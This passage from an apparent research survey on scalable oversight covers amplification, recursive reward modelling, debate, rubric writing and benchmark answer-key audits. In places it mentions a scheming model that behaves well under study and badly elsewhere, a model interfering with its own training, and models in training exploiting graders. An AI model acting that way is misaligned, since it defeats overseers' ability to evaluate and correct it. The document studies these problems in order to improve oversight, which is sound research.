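4. The improved model becomes the person's new assistant, and the cycle starts again.

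At first the model answers at random, so the person has to work out the answers alone. The model learns to answer the simple questions that the person can answer this way. The person can then answer slightly harder questions by splitting them into simple ones for the model, and the model learns to answer the harder questions too. If all goes well, the model ends up approximating an enormous team of people. Splitting each question into three, ten levels deep, would give 3¹⁰, or about 59,000, questions at the bottom level. To save the person's time, a second model learns to imitate how the person chooses subquestions and combines the answers.

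Christiano and colleagues tested amplification on five artificial tasks, such as finding the distance between two points in a network. The model learned these almost as quickly as one trained on the correct answers. Ordinary training needed tens of millions of correct answers, whereas amplification needed only tens of thousands of examples of how to split a question. But a program split the questions, and Christiano and colleagues say the experiments do not show whether people can split up real-world problems. Applying a permutation 64 times obviously divides into applying it 32 times and then 32 times more, but there is no comparable recipe for dividing up the task of judging a clinical trial.

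Suppose an engineer who has to answer "Is this analysis sound?" asks the assistants whether the code runs, whether the report matches the log and whether the totals add up. The assistants could answer all of these correctly, and the engineer would still approve the bad adjustment, because nobody had asked when the patients' blood pressure was measured. Under amplification, then, overseers have to know which subquestions to ask and how the answers bear on the original question, though they need not know the answers themselves.

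Christiano and colleagues suggest that a sophisticated model might take over finding useful subquestions. The engineer could ask what a careful reader should check in a randomised trial, and a current language model might well mention variables that the treatment affects. That would solve the problem, but the knowledge would come from textbooks in the model's original training data. Amplification alone would not have produced it, because a model trained from scratch by amplification learns its standards from how the person splits and combines questions.

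Wentworth considers an idealised version in which every assistant delegates in turn until the questions are trivial. He thinks recursion only adds to the ordinary problems of delegation. If an engineer leaves out a question at the top level, the levels below cannot supply it, although a mistake lower down might do less damage if other answers contradict it.

### Recursive reward modelling

Recursive reward modelling requires the assisted person only to recognise a good answer, whereas amplification, at least in its original form, requires them to produce one for the model to copy. It builds on reward modelling, which Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) propose in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* for users who have only an implicit understanding of what they want. A reward model learns from the user's reactions to predict which results they would favour, and reinforcement learning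 then trains an agent to produce results that the reward model scores highly.

The survey *AI Alignment* (2023) describes the recursive version as a sequence of agents. The first, A₀, learns from human feedback alone. A₀ then helps people evaluate a harder task, and their judgements train A₁. In general, Aₜ₋₁ helps people give the feedback that trains Aₜ.

The engineers might start by training one assistant to summarise what a block of code does and another to find relevant passages in a statistics textbook. Both would help them grade a third assistant that reviews whole analyses, and its reviews would help them grade the system that writes the analyses. The engineers can probably judge the code summaries, but the textbook passages are harder to judge. One passage may recommend adjusting for patients' characteristics, while another warns against adjusting for anything the treatment affects.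 Both look relevant, so if the engineers reward the assistant for finding only the first, the reviews will tend to approve bad adjustments, and the engineers will then reward the analysis system for making them.

So overseers must be able to tell good help from bad at every level, using only the help available from the level below. Leike wants people to be able to trace a difficult evaluation back to human judgements by checking each assistant's task separately, then checking the main task with the assistants' help. He does not think the method will scale indefinitely, but he needs it to work only until AI systems can do a large share of AI safety research under human supervision.

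### Debate

In debate, the overseer doesn't have to think of the questions, because an opponent has a reason to raise them. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) describes a game in which two AI systems each answer a question and then take turns making short statements. A human judge decides which one said the most useful true things. The game is zero-sum, so each debater gains by exposing the other's mistakes. The proposal assumes that lying is harder than refuting a lie, which Irving and colleagues treat as an empirical question whose answer may vary by setting.

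The judge should not stop as soon as an answer seems obvious, because the next statement may overturn it. The debate ends when one side expects that nothing more it could say would change the judge's mind. The full case for an answer is a tree of arguments, replies and replies to replies, and the judge hears only one path through it. If both sides play well, that path leads to the point where the losing side is weakest.

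Irving and colleagues support this with a result from complexity theory in which a polynomial-time procedure H replaces the human judge. In the formulas below, ∃ means "there is" and ∀ means "for every".

| Statements before the verdict | When the answer is yes | Class of problems |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | H(q) | P |
| One, by Alice | ∃x H(q, x) | NP |
| Two, by Alice and then Bob | ∃x ∀y H(q, x, y) | Σ₂P |
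| Polynomially many, in turn | ∃x₀ ∀x₁ ∃x₂ … H(q, x₀, x₁, x₂, …) | PSPACE |

In a debate of one statement, Alice supplies a witness and the judge checks it. With two statements, she wins only if she can make a statement that no reply from Bob can refute. If the number of statements can grow polynomially with the length of the question, debate can settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. PSPACE includes problems such as determining who wins a game of Go under perfect play when the number of moves is limited.

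Irving and colleagues illustrate this with a debate about how many prime numbers there are in a large range. In a small version, Alice claims that there are 26 primes below 100, when there are actually 25. She has to say how many are in each half of the range, and she says 15 below 50 and 11 from 50 to 99. Bob knows that the second figure should be 10, so he challenges it. Alice splits that range as well, and Bob again picks the part with the false count. The disputed range shrinks to 75–99, then 88–99, 88–93 and 91–93, until Alice has to claim that 91 is prime. The judge divides by 7 and gets 13, so Alice loses. The judge only has to check that Alice's counts add up and test one number. A range of a billion numbers would take only about 30 halvings.

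A human judge can decide a debate by reading very little of it. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) proves that, for essentially the same class of problems, the judge needs to look at only O(log n) places in the record of the debate, where n is the length of the input. Doubling the length of the input adds at most a roughly constant number of places.

The theorem has strong assumptions. Both debaters play optimally and have unlimited computing power, so Bob always knows which half contains the lie. The judge applies H without error and cannot be charmed or confused, and the problem has a definite answer. Under these assumptions, a suitable judge exists for any PSPACE problem, but somebody still has to choose it. H is a primality test in the primes example, but for clinical trials it would have to determine which final statements are true and what follows from them, and that knowledge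 is part of what the engineers lack. Irving and colleagues call the result an analogy and do not claim that it proves anything about human judges.

### A debate about the blood-pressure adjustment

Suppose the engineers' system concludes that the drug does not prevent strokes. Alice defends this conclusion and Bob attacks it. Alice points out that 4% of patients with normal blood pressure and 10% of those with high blood pressure had a stroke, whether they took the drug or the placebo. If the debate ended here, the engineers would side with Alice.

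Bob replies that the analysis sorted patients by a reading taken six months into the trial, after the drug had lowered many patients' pressure. If Alice disputes the timing, the engineers can look up the reading's date. If she denies that the drug changed anyone's pressure, she has to explain why 800 of the 1,000 drug patients had normal pressure at six months but only 300 of the placebo patients did, even though patients were assigned at random.

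Alice can argue that a fair analysis compares like with like. Bob then points out that the drug group has 500 more people with normal pressure than the placebo group. Moving 500 people from a 10% risk to a 4% risk prevents 30 strokes, which is exactly the difference between the totals of 82 and 52. An analysis that compares only people with the same pressure misses those 30, because the drug prevents them by lowering pressure.

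Alice might finally say that the 30-stroke gap was luck. The engineers can test this with a short program that randomly divides the 134 strokes between two groups of 1,000, many thousands of times. A gap of 30 or more appears in only about one in a hundred of these divisions.

To judge this debate, the engineers have to read a date, multiply, write a simple program and accept that random assignment makes two large groups alike. They don't need to know the rule about adjustment beforehand, because Bob knows it. Debate also helps with false flags, which a single monitor can raise fluently with no opponent to rebut them. If the analysis had adjusted for blood pressure measured before the trial and Bob had objected, Alice could have pointed to the date and explained why it matters.

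But the example favors debate, because every dispute in it ends in something the engineers can look up or count. Alice might instead have argued that the placebo patients who dropped out were healthier than the ones who stayed. If nobody recorded the health of those who dropped out, the debate could end in a question that statisticians disagree about.

### When nobody can find the flaw

A debater may know that a conclusion is false but be unable to say where the argument for it goes wrong. Researchers call this the problem of obfuscated arguments. Leike compares it to testing whether a very large number is prime. A quick statistical test can show that the number is not prime without revealing any of its divisors, which may be far harder to find.

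In the halving debate, suppose a 200-digit number is the product of two 100-digit primes, and Alice claims that it is prime. She says that there is no divisor in the lower half of the possible range and none in the upper half. Bob knows from the statistical test that one of these statements is false, but not which one. To reach the divisor, he would have to pick the correct half about 330 times in a row. Alice doesn't know where the divisor is either, so the lie takes her almost no effort. In the 2018 theorem, Bob can find the divisor because he has unlimited computing power, which no real debater has.

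The judge has no good rule for such cases. If Bob loses whenever he cannot locate a flaw, Alice can win with false arguments that are complicated enough. If Bob wins whenever he says there must be a flaw somewhere, he can defeat true arguments by making that claim. Engineers would likewise have to choose between dismissing and trusting a monitor that reported "the conclusion is wrong, but the mistake could be in any of 200 steps".

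Leike replies that people could learn how the statistical test works and accept its result as evidence, so this case isn't a serious obstacle to recursive reward modelling. He is more concerned about systems that have reliable hunches nobody can support with evidence. An assistant can point out that the evidence is missing, and the overseers can then reject the work, but they will also reject correct work. Even that is sometimes difficult. In one of his examples, an AI system designs a drug by predicting its effects on the body but cannot explain them. People could not judge the drug's safety without trials, and the trials would miss side effects that appear slowly. In 2022 he expected the hardest obstacles to be elsewhere, partly because his team had struggled to demonstrate such hidden knowledge cleanly in the models of the time.

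In 2023, Jonah Brown-Cohen, Geoffrey Irving and Georgios Piliouras introduced doubly-efficient debate to reduce the work required of the honest debater, who can win in a polynomial number of steps even against a dishonest debater who uses exponentially many. The protocol is for tasks that a person could in principle complete by following a written procedure of manageable length, using human judgement at some steps. One debater carries out the procedure, the other points to a step that went wrong, and the judge examines that step. A flaw is hard to hide because every step can be checked. But the overseers need to know a procedure they would trust, and the engineers have none for judging a trial.

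Their prover-estimator debate, from 2025, addresses obfuscated arguments. Alice, the prover, breaks her claim into subclaims. Bob, the estimator, gives a probability that each subclaim is true, without having to say which one is false. Alice then has to choose a subclaim and argue that Bob's estimate is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that subclaim.

Suppose Alice's argument needs 100 subclaims to be true, and Bob has good reason to think one is false but can't tell which. He gives each a 99% probability of being true. If the judge treats the subclaims as independent, the chance that all 100 are true is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, so the argument does not establish its conclusion. To win, Alice has to show that one of Bob's estimates is wrong. She doesn't know where the flaw is either, so she has no better estimate to offer.

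An honest prover can have difficulty defending the same kind of argument. If all 100 subclaims are true, each of Bob's estimates is only one percentage point too low, which is hard to demonstrate, but together they reduce the conclusion's probability from 100% to 37%. The protocol's guarantee for honest provers therefore requires the argument to be stable, meaning that small changes in the subclaims' probabilities change the conclusion's probability only slightly. An argument with three independent lines of evidence, each sufficient on its own, is stable. If each line is 90% likely to hold, at least one holds with probability 99.9%, and lowering each to 89% still gives 99.87%.

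A true claim may not have a stable argument. A long mathematical proof fails if one step is false, so it is unstable unless the estimator can become almost certain of each step. In other fields, people often support a conclusion in several ways, which helps. But the overseers would still need to judge the simplest subclaims correctly and know how the subclaims combine.

### Disputed judgements and shared errors

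Bowkis and colleagues, who include Irving, doubt that the existing proposals are enough for hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks, partly because splitting up such a task may leave parts that are also fuzzy. For example, someone still has to judge how much an experiment on one model reveals about a more advanced one, and a wrong judgement could invalidate any safety assessment that relies on the experiment. Amplification, recursive reward modelling and debate also all assume that one person can judge each subtask clearly and correctly, but experts may disagree.

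According to Bowkis and colleagues, decomposition still helps as long as people judge each part more reliably than they would judge the whole. They consider it an open question how often that is true in safety research. In the engineers' debate, it was true of the date and the arithmetic. It would be less true if the company wanted to give the drug to 85-year-olds after testing it only on people under 70. Splitting up that decision might produce useful facts about ageing and blood pressure, but someone would still have to decide how far the trial's result carries over.

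The second reason concerns recombining the parts. In debate, the parts usually form a deductive argument, so the conclusion follows if every part is true. An overall assessment of an AI system's safety instead combines many uncertain results, and whoever combines them has to know how correlated the errors in those results are.

Checking the results two at a time may not reveal that their errors are related. Suppose that each of three studies is wrong half the time, and that for some hidden reason the number of wrong studies is always odd. Then either all three are wrong or only one is, and it could be any of the three. If these four cases are equally likely, any two studies look independent, because both are wrong a quarter of the time. But all three are also wrong a quarter of the time, twice as often as independence would predict. Real dependencies will rarely be this neat, and Bowkis and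 colleagues add that they can change suddenly. For example, if a new model learns to interfere with its own training, every study that had ruled this out may fail at the same time.

Relying on fewer studies simplifies the calculation, but then the overseers have to trust whoever chose them. Bowkis and colleagues suggest having an agent replace a large body of research with a few new studies designed to capture what it showed. Developers could score these studies by how well a separate agent, reading only them, predicts the original conclusions. People would have less to read and fewer dependencies to track. However, if the original studies shared a mistake, a faithful condensation would presumably preserve it.

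This second objection matters less for the engineers' trial than for a safety assessment of a new AI model, because the bad adjustment is a single error and one correct argument is enough to expose it. The objection would apply to the engineers if they asked a monitor whether 50 trials together showed that a drug was safe.

### Judging the process as well as the work

People often trust work they cannot assess because they know something about how it was made. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), Carlsmith calls an evaluation output-focused to the extent that it examines the work itself, and process-focused to the extent that it examines what produced it. His example is a string theory textbook written by professors. A physicist could check its equations, while another reader might rely on what they know about the professors. In practice, most evaluation mixes the two.

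Carlsmith counts decomposition and debate as ways to improve output-focused evaluation, but he doubts that they can bridge every gap in knowledge. He imagines a large team of ordinary crowd workers evaluating new research in string theory. They seem poorly equipped for this, even with the work split into many small tasks and AI systems debating the relevant points in front of them. Human physicists might be in much the same position with the research of a far more capable AI system. But Carlsmith is mainly interested in AI systems about as good as the best human researchers, and he expects these systems' work to be substantially easier to evaluate.

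For AI systems, process-focused evaluation means finding out how a system's behaviour carries over from work people can judge to work they cannot. Carlsmith says researchers can gather evidence by running experiments on the system's behaviour and by using transparency techniques to study what happens inside it. They might also train a system to imitate one trusted researcher closely enough that they would expect it to behave like that person on new problems. Carlsmith considers it an open question whether this would work.

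The engineers could use process-focused evaluation without learning much statistics. They could ask biostatisticians to test the monitor on analyses with planted errors, and they could find out whether its labels came from people who know the field. They would still have to know which experts to trust and whether their trial resembles the test cases. If the drug worked in an unusual way, good results on ordinary trials might not carry over to theirs.

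Such evidence is less useful when a system is trying to mislead the people studying it. A scheming model, one that secretly pursues its own goals, could behave well in the experiments and badly elsewhere. Carlsmith therefore considers detecting and preventing scheming an especially important part of process-focused evaluation. People usually have good evidence that a human colleague is honestly trying to do good research, but they may find it harder to get the same evidence about an AI system.

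The help available also varies between fields. Carlsmith is most optimistic about work that people can test with experiments or formal methods such as mathematical proof. He is more worried about what he calls conceptual research, such as philosophy, forecasting the distant future and some safety research, where people can only think and argue, and still disagree. He suggests automating the experimental part of safety research first and using it to test and improve both kinds of evaluation. For conceptual questions, though, researchers would have few known answers to test a monitor against, so they might have to study it in other fields and hope the results carry over.

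## How hard rubrics are to write: evidence from benchmarks and audits

Amplification, recursive reward modelling and debate all still require overseers to supply a standard, even if only for the smallest parts of the work. Overseers often write that standard as a rubric. If rubrics for harder tasks take more work to write and contain more mistakes, monitors will tend to be worst on the work where overseers most need them. Most of the evidence comes from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks for comparing AI systems. Somebody had to write a rubric or an answer key for each benchmark, and other people have sometimes checked it.

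### A simple model of completeness

Suppose good work on a task has to meet n requirements, and a rubric writer lists each one with probability p, independently of the others. The rubric is then complete with probability pⁿ.

| Requirements | Chance of a complete rubric, p = 95% | Chance of a complete rubric, p = 99% | Average number missing, p = 95% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 77% | 95% | 0.25 |
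| 20 | 36% | 82% | 1 |
| 100 | 0.6% | 37% | 5 |

If a task has 100 requirements, an author would need a 99.9% chance of listing each one to write a complete rubric nine times out of ten.

A harder task might have more requirements, or requirements that are harder to think of. With p at 95%, doubling the number of requirements from 20 to 40 lowers the chance of a complete rubric from 36% to 13%. Keeping 20 requirements but lowering p to 90% reduces that chance to 12%. More time helps with a long list but not with a requirement the author has never heard of. Counting incomplete rubrics doesn't show which problem their authors had.

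Completeness is a strict standard, though. With 100 requirements, the author still lists 95 on average. If failures are spread evenly across the requirements, a monitor that applies the rubric perfectly catches 95% of them, the same share as with 20 requirements. The five missing requirements matter more when failures concentrate on them. Training can cause this because it doesn't penalize the model for faults that no criterion covers. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) tries to fix this problem.

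The least realistic assumption is that writers miss each requirement independently of the others. The engineers with the clinical trial would list the requirements about code and logs but miss nearly all of those that depend on knowing how a treatment affects later measurements. When omissions cluster like this, having more requirements lowers the chance of a complete rubric by less than it would under independence. In the extreme case, 95% of writers know the field and list every requirement while the other 5% list none, so 95% of rubrics are complete however many requirements there are.

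A second reader who independently spots 95% of the omissions raises the chance that a rubric covers all 100 requirements from 0.6% to 78%. A second engineer with the same gaps in knowledge would barely raise it.

Finally, n depends partly on the rubric's author, who can write "adjusts for suitable variables" as one criterion or as a dozen specific ones. The broad version omits nothing, but the monitor then has to identify the suitable variables itself. The model also doesn't account for criteria that are wrong or too strict, which turn out to be common.

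### The cost of expert rubrics

Two OpenAI benchmarks from 2025 illustrate how much work rubrics can take to write. HealthBench grades AI systems' replies in 5,000 medical conversations. It has 48,562 criteria, or about ten per conversation, and 262 physicians contributed to it. PaperBench grades AI systems' attempts to reproduce 20 machine-learning papers. It has 8,316 criteria, or about 416 per paper, and the papers' own authors helped to write them. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on rubrics, gives the size of both benchmarks.

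The survey gives working hours for two other benchmarks. ResearchRubrics, which grades long research reports, took more than 2,800 hours of human labour for about 2,600 criteria, or just over an hour per criterion. ExpertLongBench took more than ten hours of expert time per task.

The difference between ten criteria and 416 probably reflects the size of the tasks more than their difficulty. Reproducing a paper involves hundreds of steps, many of which a competent programmer could check, whereas a medical reply has fewer requirements, but someone without medical training might be unable to name half of them. In the model's terms, these figures provide evidence about n but little about p.

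A rubric author also can't find every requirement by reading the instructions. In ResearchRubrics, 39.4% of the criteria cover things that users expect but never state. An author has to know the field, or the users, to think of these.

Language models could write rubrics far more cheaply. *From Cases to Criteria* (2026) compares generated rubrics with the physicians' rubrics in HealthBench. With the simplest method, the generated rubrics contained about 15% of the physicians' criteria, and about 30% of the generated criteria matched one of the physicians'. Supplying rubrics from a general-purpose benchmark as examples did not improve the match. The paper attributes this to healthcare's need for more clinically specific criteria and to the different professional standards that experts on different benchmarks may follow.

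The 15% may not measure omissions alone, because two physicians writing rubrics for the same conversation would also choose somewhat different criteria. If it did, p would be far below 95% for a model writing medical rubrics. Without knowing how much physicians would agree, it is hard to tell how much of the mismatch is a failure by the model.

### Recognising quality without a rubric

Experts may recognise good work without being able to list what makes it good. *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen et al., 2026) tested this with 51 lawyers and 30 legal tasks, such as making a clause in a warrant agreement more favourable to the client. A language model wrote the answers, following instructions to make each one excellent, good or intermediate on six qualities, including precision and nuance. On some tasks the lawyers scored each answer with a rubric written by legal experts and reviewed by other experts,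 and on other tasks they chose the better of two answers.

The lawyers chose the better answer in 66.9% of pairs. Their rubric scores were higher for the better answer in 54.2% of pairs, counting ties as half, which is only slightly better than chance. The median time was 1.9 minutes for a choice and 4.7 minutes for a rubric score.

The gap looks larger when all the lawyers' judgements on a task are combined. The rank correlation with the intended order, which is 1 for a perfect match and 0 for no relation, averaged 0.908 for choices and 0.150 for rubrics. With only three levels to rank, combining judgements can turn a modest but consistent tendency into a nearly perfect order, so the percentages for single judgements better indicate how reliable one lawyer's choice is.

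Most of the rubrics' criteria did not separate better answers from worse ones. When Yang and colleagues compared answers of different quality on a single criterion, about three quarters of the comparisons were ties.

But the lawyers may have preferred the better answers partly because they were longer, as they were in 99.3% of pairs. When the researchers replaced the weaker answer with a new version longer than the excellent one, the lawyers chose the excellent answer 43.7% of the time, down from 70.3%. If being longer helps an answer as much as being shorter hurts it, length is associated with about 66% of the lawyers' original advantage over chance. Some of that may be legitimate, since a longer legal answer can cover more exceptions. The rubrics were also at a disadvantage because they were not designed around the six qualities that the researchers varied.

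So the study is fairly good evidence that even reviewed expert rubrics can miss differences in quality, but weaker evidence that lawyers' choices capture the substance that rubrics leave out. When overseers know the field, labelling comparisons may be an easier way to specify what they want than writing a rubric. The engineers would gain little from labelling comparisons, because they might well prefer an analysis with the bad adjustment.

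Rubric writers may also produce better criteria once they have seen some work. In *Efficient Test-Time Adaptation through Human-Agent Interaction* (Wang, Gandhi and colleagues, 2026), people revised paper abstracts or charts with an AI agent over several rounds, and a language model turned their edits and comments into a rubric. The researchers then scored the agent's first attempts, which they knew were imperfect because the users had gone on to revise them. Rubrics that a model wrote from the instructions alone gave these attempts average scores of 98.3% for abstracts and 88.7% for charts, while rubrics based on the revisions gave 82.3% and 66.4%.

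Wang and colleagues also compared the revision-based rubrics with handwritten ones. Both caught about as many failures in abstracts, but the revision-based rubrics caught 17.9% more in charts. Senior PhD students in computer science wrote the handwritten rubrics for abstracts, while general workers wrote those for charts. Wang and colleagues conjecture that the students' greater expertise and motivation explain the difference.

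The comparison can't establish that less knowledgeable rubric writers omit more, although the result would fit that view. Each group worked on only one kind of task, so rubrics for charts may simply be harder to write. The chart workers were also not novices, since the researchers had recruited people with substantial experience in data analysis. Each person wrote a single rubric for all tasks of one kind, while the revisions produced a separate rubric for every task.

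A lower score also doesn't necessarily mean that a rubric has caught more failures. About 30% of the criteria from the revisions reflected individual preferences more than a shared standard, so some of the extra "failures" may have been matters of taste.

### Eight ways a rubric can fail

Rubrics can fail in ways other than omission. *RIFT* (Qi, Dickens and colleagues, 2026) sorts rubric failures into eight categories, based on 85 rubrics written by people or language models. Three experts labelled the rubrics in batches and revised the categories after each batch until they needed no new ones.

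| Failure mode | What is wrong with the rubric | Share of people's rubrics | Share of models' rubrics |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Subjective | It uses terms such as "insightful" without a standard for applying them | 53% | 87% |
| Non-atomic | It bundles requirements together, so graders can't give partial credit | 26% | 60% |
| Ungrounded | It asks graders to check facts without giving them enough to check against | 42% | 47% |
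| Misaligned or rigid | It grades the wrong thing or is needlessly strict | 63% | 20% |
| Missing criteria | It has no criterion for something the work should do | 47% | 37% |
| Hackable | An answer can easily get a top score without being much better | 0% | 13% |
| Low signal | Answers of very different quality get similar scores | 21% | 40% |
| Redundant criteria | It counts the same requirement more than once | 26% | 23% |

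The percentages are consistent with samples of only 19 rubrics written by people and 30 written by models. If those were the sample sizes, the 47% for missing criteria in people's rubrics has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 24% to 71%, and its difference from the models' 37% could easily be due to chance. The difference in rigidity is large enough to take more seriously. Missing criteria cause a monitor to miss failures, and rigid criteria cause it to raise false alarms. The people in this sample seem to have had at least as much trouble with rigidity as with missing criteria.

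Even an exact rate of incomplete rubrics would not determine p, the probability that an author lists a given requirement, because the rate also depends on how many requirements each task has. A rate of 47% would fit p = 95% if tasks had about 12 requirements, or p = 99% if they had about 64. The rates also combine easy and hard tasks, so they don't show whether omissions become more common as tasks get harder.

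Overseers might ask a model to look for the flaws. Qi and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 the taxonomy and tested it on 50 rubrics, using F1, a measure that combines precision and recall and equals 1 for a perfect detector. The model scored 0.86 for subjective wording, but a detector that flagged every rubric would score about 0.85 if about three quarters of the rubrics had this flaw, as in the table. For missing criteria, the model scored 0.69, better than the roughly 0.58 from flagging every rubric. It scored zero for hackable rubrics because it correctly flagged none.

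### Errors in answer keys

Like a rubric, an answer key is a specification, because it defines which answers count as correct. Audits of answer keys measure specification errors more directly than most studies of rubrics do, and they cover tasks with relatively clear right answers.

SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 programming problems from real software projects, with tests that a correct solution should pass. Although people had already screened the problems for flaws, OpenAI reported in February 2026 that at least 59.4% of the 138 it audited had flawed tests that reject correct solutions. It had picked those 138 because models often failed them, so the figure does not apply to the whole benchmark. The flawed problems it found, about 82, make up 16% of the benchmark, but the true share may be higher because the audit did not cover the other 362.

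A high rate of flawed tests among failed problems doesn't show that harder problems have worse tests, because a test that rejects correct solutions makes an easy problem look hard. Suppose 82 flawed tests are spread evenly over easy and hard problems. Models fail all 82 problems because of the tests, and another 56 because the problems are difficult. Then 59% of the failed problems have flawed tests, even though the flaws are unrelated to difficulty.

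Selecting problems that models failed also biases the audit toward finding tests that are too strict, since those tests cause failures. Tests that are too lax let wrong solutions pass, so most problems with such tests would be among the 362 outside the audit. The audit therefore provides little evidence about how often specifications are too lax, a flaw that would make a monitor miss failures.

OpenAI has also estimated that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-bench Pro, a newer and harder programming benchmark, are broken. That is higher than 16%, but it does not establish a trend, because the 16% is a minimum and comes from a different selection of problems.

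Experts make many mistakes in answer keys even in mathematics, where answers are definite, at least when the problems are hard. In June 2026, the research organisation Epoch AI revised FrontierMath, its collection of very difficult problems, to address errors in 42% of them. That figure combines several tiers of difficulty, however, and an easier collection might also turn out to have many errors if people checked it as closely.

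*Claw-Eval* (Ye, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports a better result. The benchmark tests AI agents on 300 tasks, such as coordinating several online services, and human auditors judged most of its rubrics adequate. It has 2,159 rubric items, an average of 7.2 per task. In the simple model, an author who lists each requirement with probability 95% writes a complete rubric for seven requirements 70% of the time, so the audit result is about what the model predicts. "Adequate" is also a lower standard than free of errors.

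Many of the items are also easy to specify. They include fixed checks on file contents and on whether the agent took a forbidden action, and 86 of the tasks have explicit rules about such actions. An overseer could write many of these items without knowing much about the subject, and they were still useful. Ye and colleagues report that an ordinary model judge missed 44% of the safety violations that their combination of fixed checks, logs and model judgement detected. The audit is therefore encouraging mainly for rubrics that are short or cover conduct failures.

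### A theorem about fixed rubrics

Chen and colleagues argue that rubrics also have a mathematical limit, which they call the Cross-Task Failure Theorem. Gupta, Shandilya and colleagues proved it in *CARMO* (2024) under the name "Failure of a Fixed Finite Rubric".

In the theorem, each criterion cᵢ gives every possible answer a number, and the rubric's score is a weighted sum:

score = α₁c₁ + α₂c₂ + … + αₙcₙ + β

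For any fixed list of criteria, some measure of true quality, R, is uncorrelated with the score no matter how the author weights the criteria. The best prediction of R from the score is then R's average.

In the proof, each criterion is a vector with one coordinate for every possible answer. Together with the constant β, the n criteria span at most n + 1 dimensions. If there are more than n + 1 possible answers, some direction is at right angles to all the criteria and the constant, and R can point in that direction.

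For example, suppose the only criterion is how many variables an analysis adjusts for. Equal numbers of analyses adjust for one, two and three variables, and only those that adjust for two are correct. Quality rises from one variable to two and falls from two to three, so the best straight line is flat and the score can't distinguish correct analyses from incorrect ones. But a monitor could identify every correct analysis by checking whether the count is two. The theorem limits weighted sums, and a monitor may be able to use the criteria in another way.

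A larger limitation is that the rubric comes first in the theorem, and R is then constructed to defeat it. Someone who starts with a particular task can choose criteria that fit it, so the theorem doesn't rule out a good rubric for any given task, however hard. It also has little bearing on benchmarks such as PaperBench, where each task has its own rubric.

Chen and colleagues claim that as tasks become more varied, the probability that a fixed rubric matches true quality approaches zero. Their proof doesn't support this, because it shows only that some bad match exists and assigns no probabilities to different kinds of task. Gupta and colleagues are more cautious and say they do not intend their theorems to refute fixed criteria in complex real-world settings. The result is a reason not to use one rubric for everything, but it includes no measure of difficulty, so it cannot show how errors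 grow as difficulty increases.

### What is known about the scaling

Rubrics clearly take more effort to write when they have to cover more work. Specifications for difficult tasks often contain mistakes, even when experts write them. It is much less clear how quickly the error rate rises with difficulty, or how much of any rise comes from longer lists of requirements rather than from requirements the writers don't know about. Nobody appears to have measured this across a controlled range of difficulty.

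Some benchmarks already have difficulty levels that researchers could use. Claw-Eval, for example, sorts its 161 general tasks into 71 easy, 47 medium and 43 hard. But the easy tasks mostly use a single service and the hard ones require coordinating several systems, so a higher error rate on the hard tasks might only reflect their length.

A controlled study would need to vary the number of requirements and the knowledge they demand separately. Biostatisticians could agree on the requirements for a set of trial analyses, some with 10 requirements and others with 40. Within each group, some analyses would need only general programming knowledge, while others would depend heavily on statistics. Engineers and other biostatisticians would then write rubrics for all the analyses, and reviewers would spend equal time checking each rubric. If the engineers omitted the same share of requirements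 from the short and long lists, but a much larger share for the statistical analyses, giving them more time to write longer rubrics would help little.

Like sandwiching, this design needs experts who know the answers. On the hardest tasks, reviewers may have the same gaps in knowledge as the rubric writers and find few omissions, so the measured error rate could fall even as the true rate rises.

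## Experiments that train or grade AI systems with rubrics

People often write rubrics for a model, called a grader, to apply. The grader checks a piece of work against the rubric's criteria, and its score either measures another model's performance or serves as the reward in that model's training. A grader does much the same job as a monitor, so experiments on graders show what happens when a specification is flawed. A more capable grader will help if the current one misapplies a sound criterion, but even a perfect grader won't check a requirement that the rubric leaves out.

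### Making the most of a scarce expert

Reinforcement learning can require a hundred thousand grades, far more than an expert could give. Ye and Benton (2026), in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, tested how much of the benefit remains when the expert grades only a small share of the work. A strong model played the expert in both experiments. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, learned to write short stories with Claude Opus 4.1 as the expert, and Claude Haiku 4.5 learned to plan experiments in AI safety research with Claude Opus 4.5 as the expert.

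For most of the training, the grader was a copy of the weaker model, guided by the expert's comments on a sample of answers. This works for a while, but then the model in training starts to produce answers that the grader rates highly and the expert does not. In the rubric experiments, Ye and Benton checked regularly whether this had happened. When it had, they collected new comments from the expert, revised the rubric and resumed training.

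The study measured the performance gap recovered, where 0% is the model's performance before training and 100% is its performance when trained directly on the expert's grades.

| What the grader received | Stories | Experiment plans |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The expert's grading prompt only | 8% | 39% |
| Rubrics based on the expert's comments | Up to 35%, with about 50 times fewer expert grades | About 35%, with about 30 times fewer |
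| Fine-tuning on the expert's full written feedback | About 80% with up to 20 times fewer, or 100% with 3 times fewer | 100%, with 10 times fewer |

Rubrics helped considerably with the stories, but with the experiment plans they did no better than the plain prompt. The full gap for the plans was 18 points on the expert's 100-point scale, so 35% and 39% of it differ by less than a point. Ye and Benton also ran each method only once or twice. In both experiments, performance improved little after the first revision. Ye and Benton suggest that once a model has trained against a grader, changing the grader's prompt no longer corrects the grader's judgement enough.

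The expert's written comments mattered more than its scores. For the stories, a grader that learned from the comments alone did as well as one that learned from both. When the grader learned from scores alone, the model began to exploit it within 200 training steps of every update. A score of 60 doesn't show whether the plot or the dialogue was weak, so the grader may learn to associate the score with something irrelevant, such as length.

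Each rubric drew on only ten graded answers, but the story experiment used about 3,000 expert grades. Most were used to choose between rubrics and to check whether the current one still worked. Even the lightest fine-tuning settings began with 3,000 graded answers. If a biostatistician needed half an hour to grade each trial analysis, 3,000 would take 1,500 hours.

These experiments test what to do when expertise is scarce. The expert could judge any answer it read, and Ye and Benton limited only the number of answers it read. They also treated its scores as correct, so a model that recovered 100% of the gap would have learned to repeat any mistake the expert consistently overlooked. If the engineers with the clinical trial had served as the expert, the method might have recovered the whole gap as measured by their scores, while teaching the grader to praise the blood-pressure adjustment.

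### What a correctly applied rubric can miss

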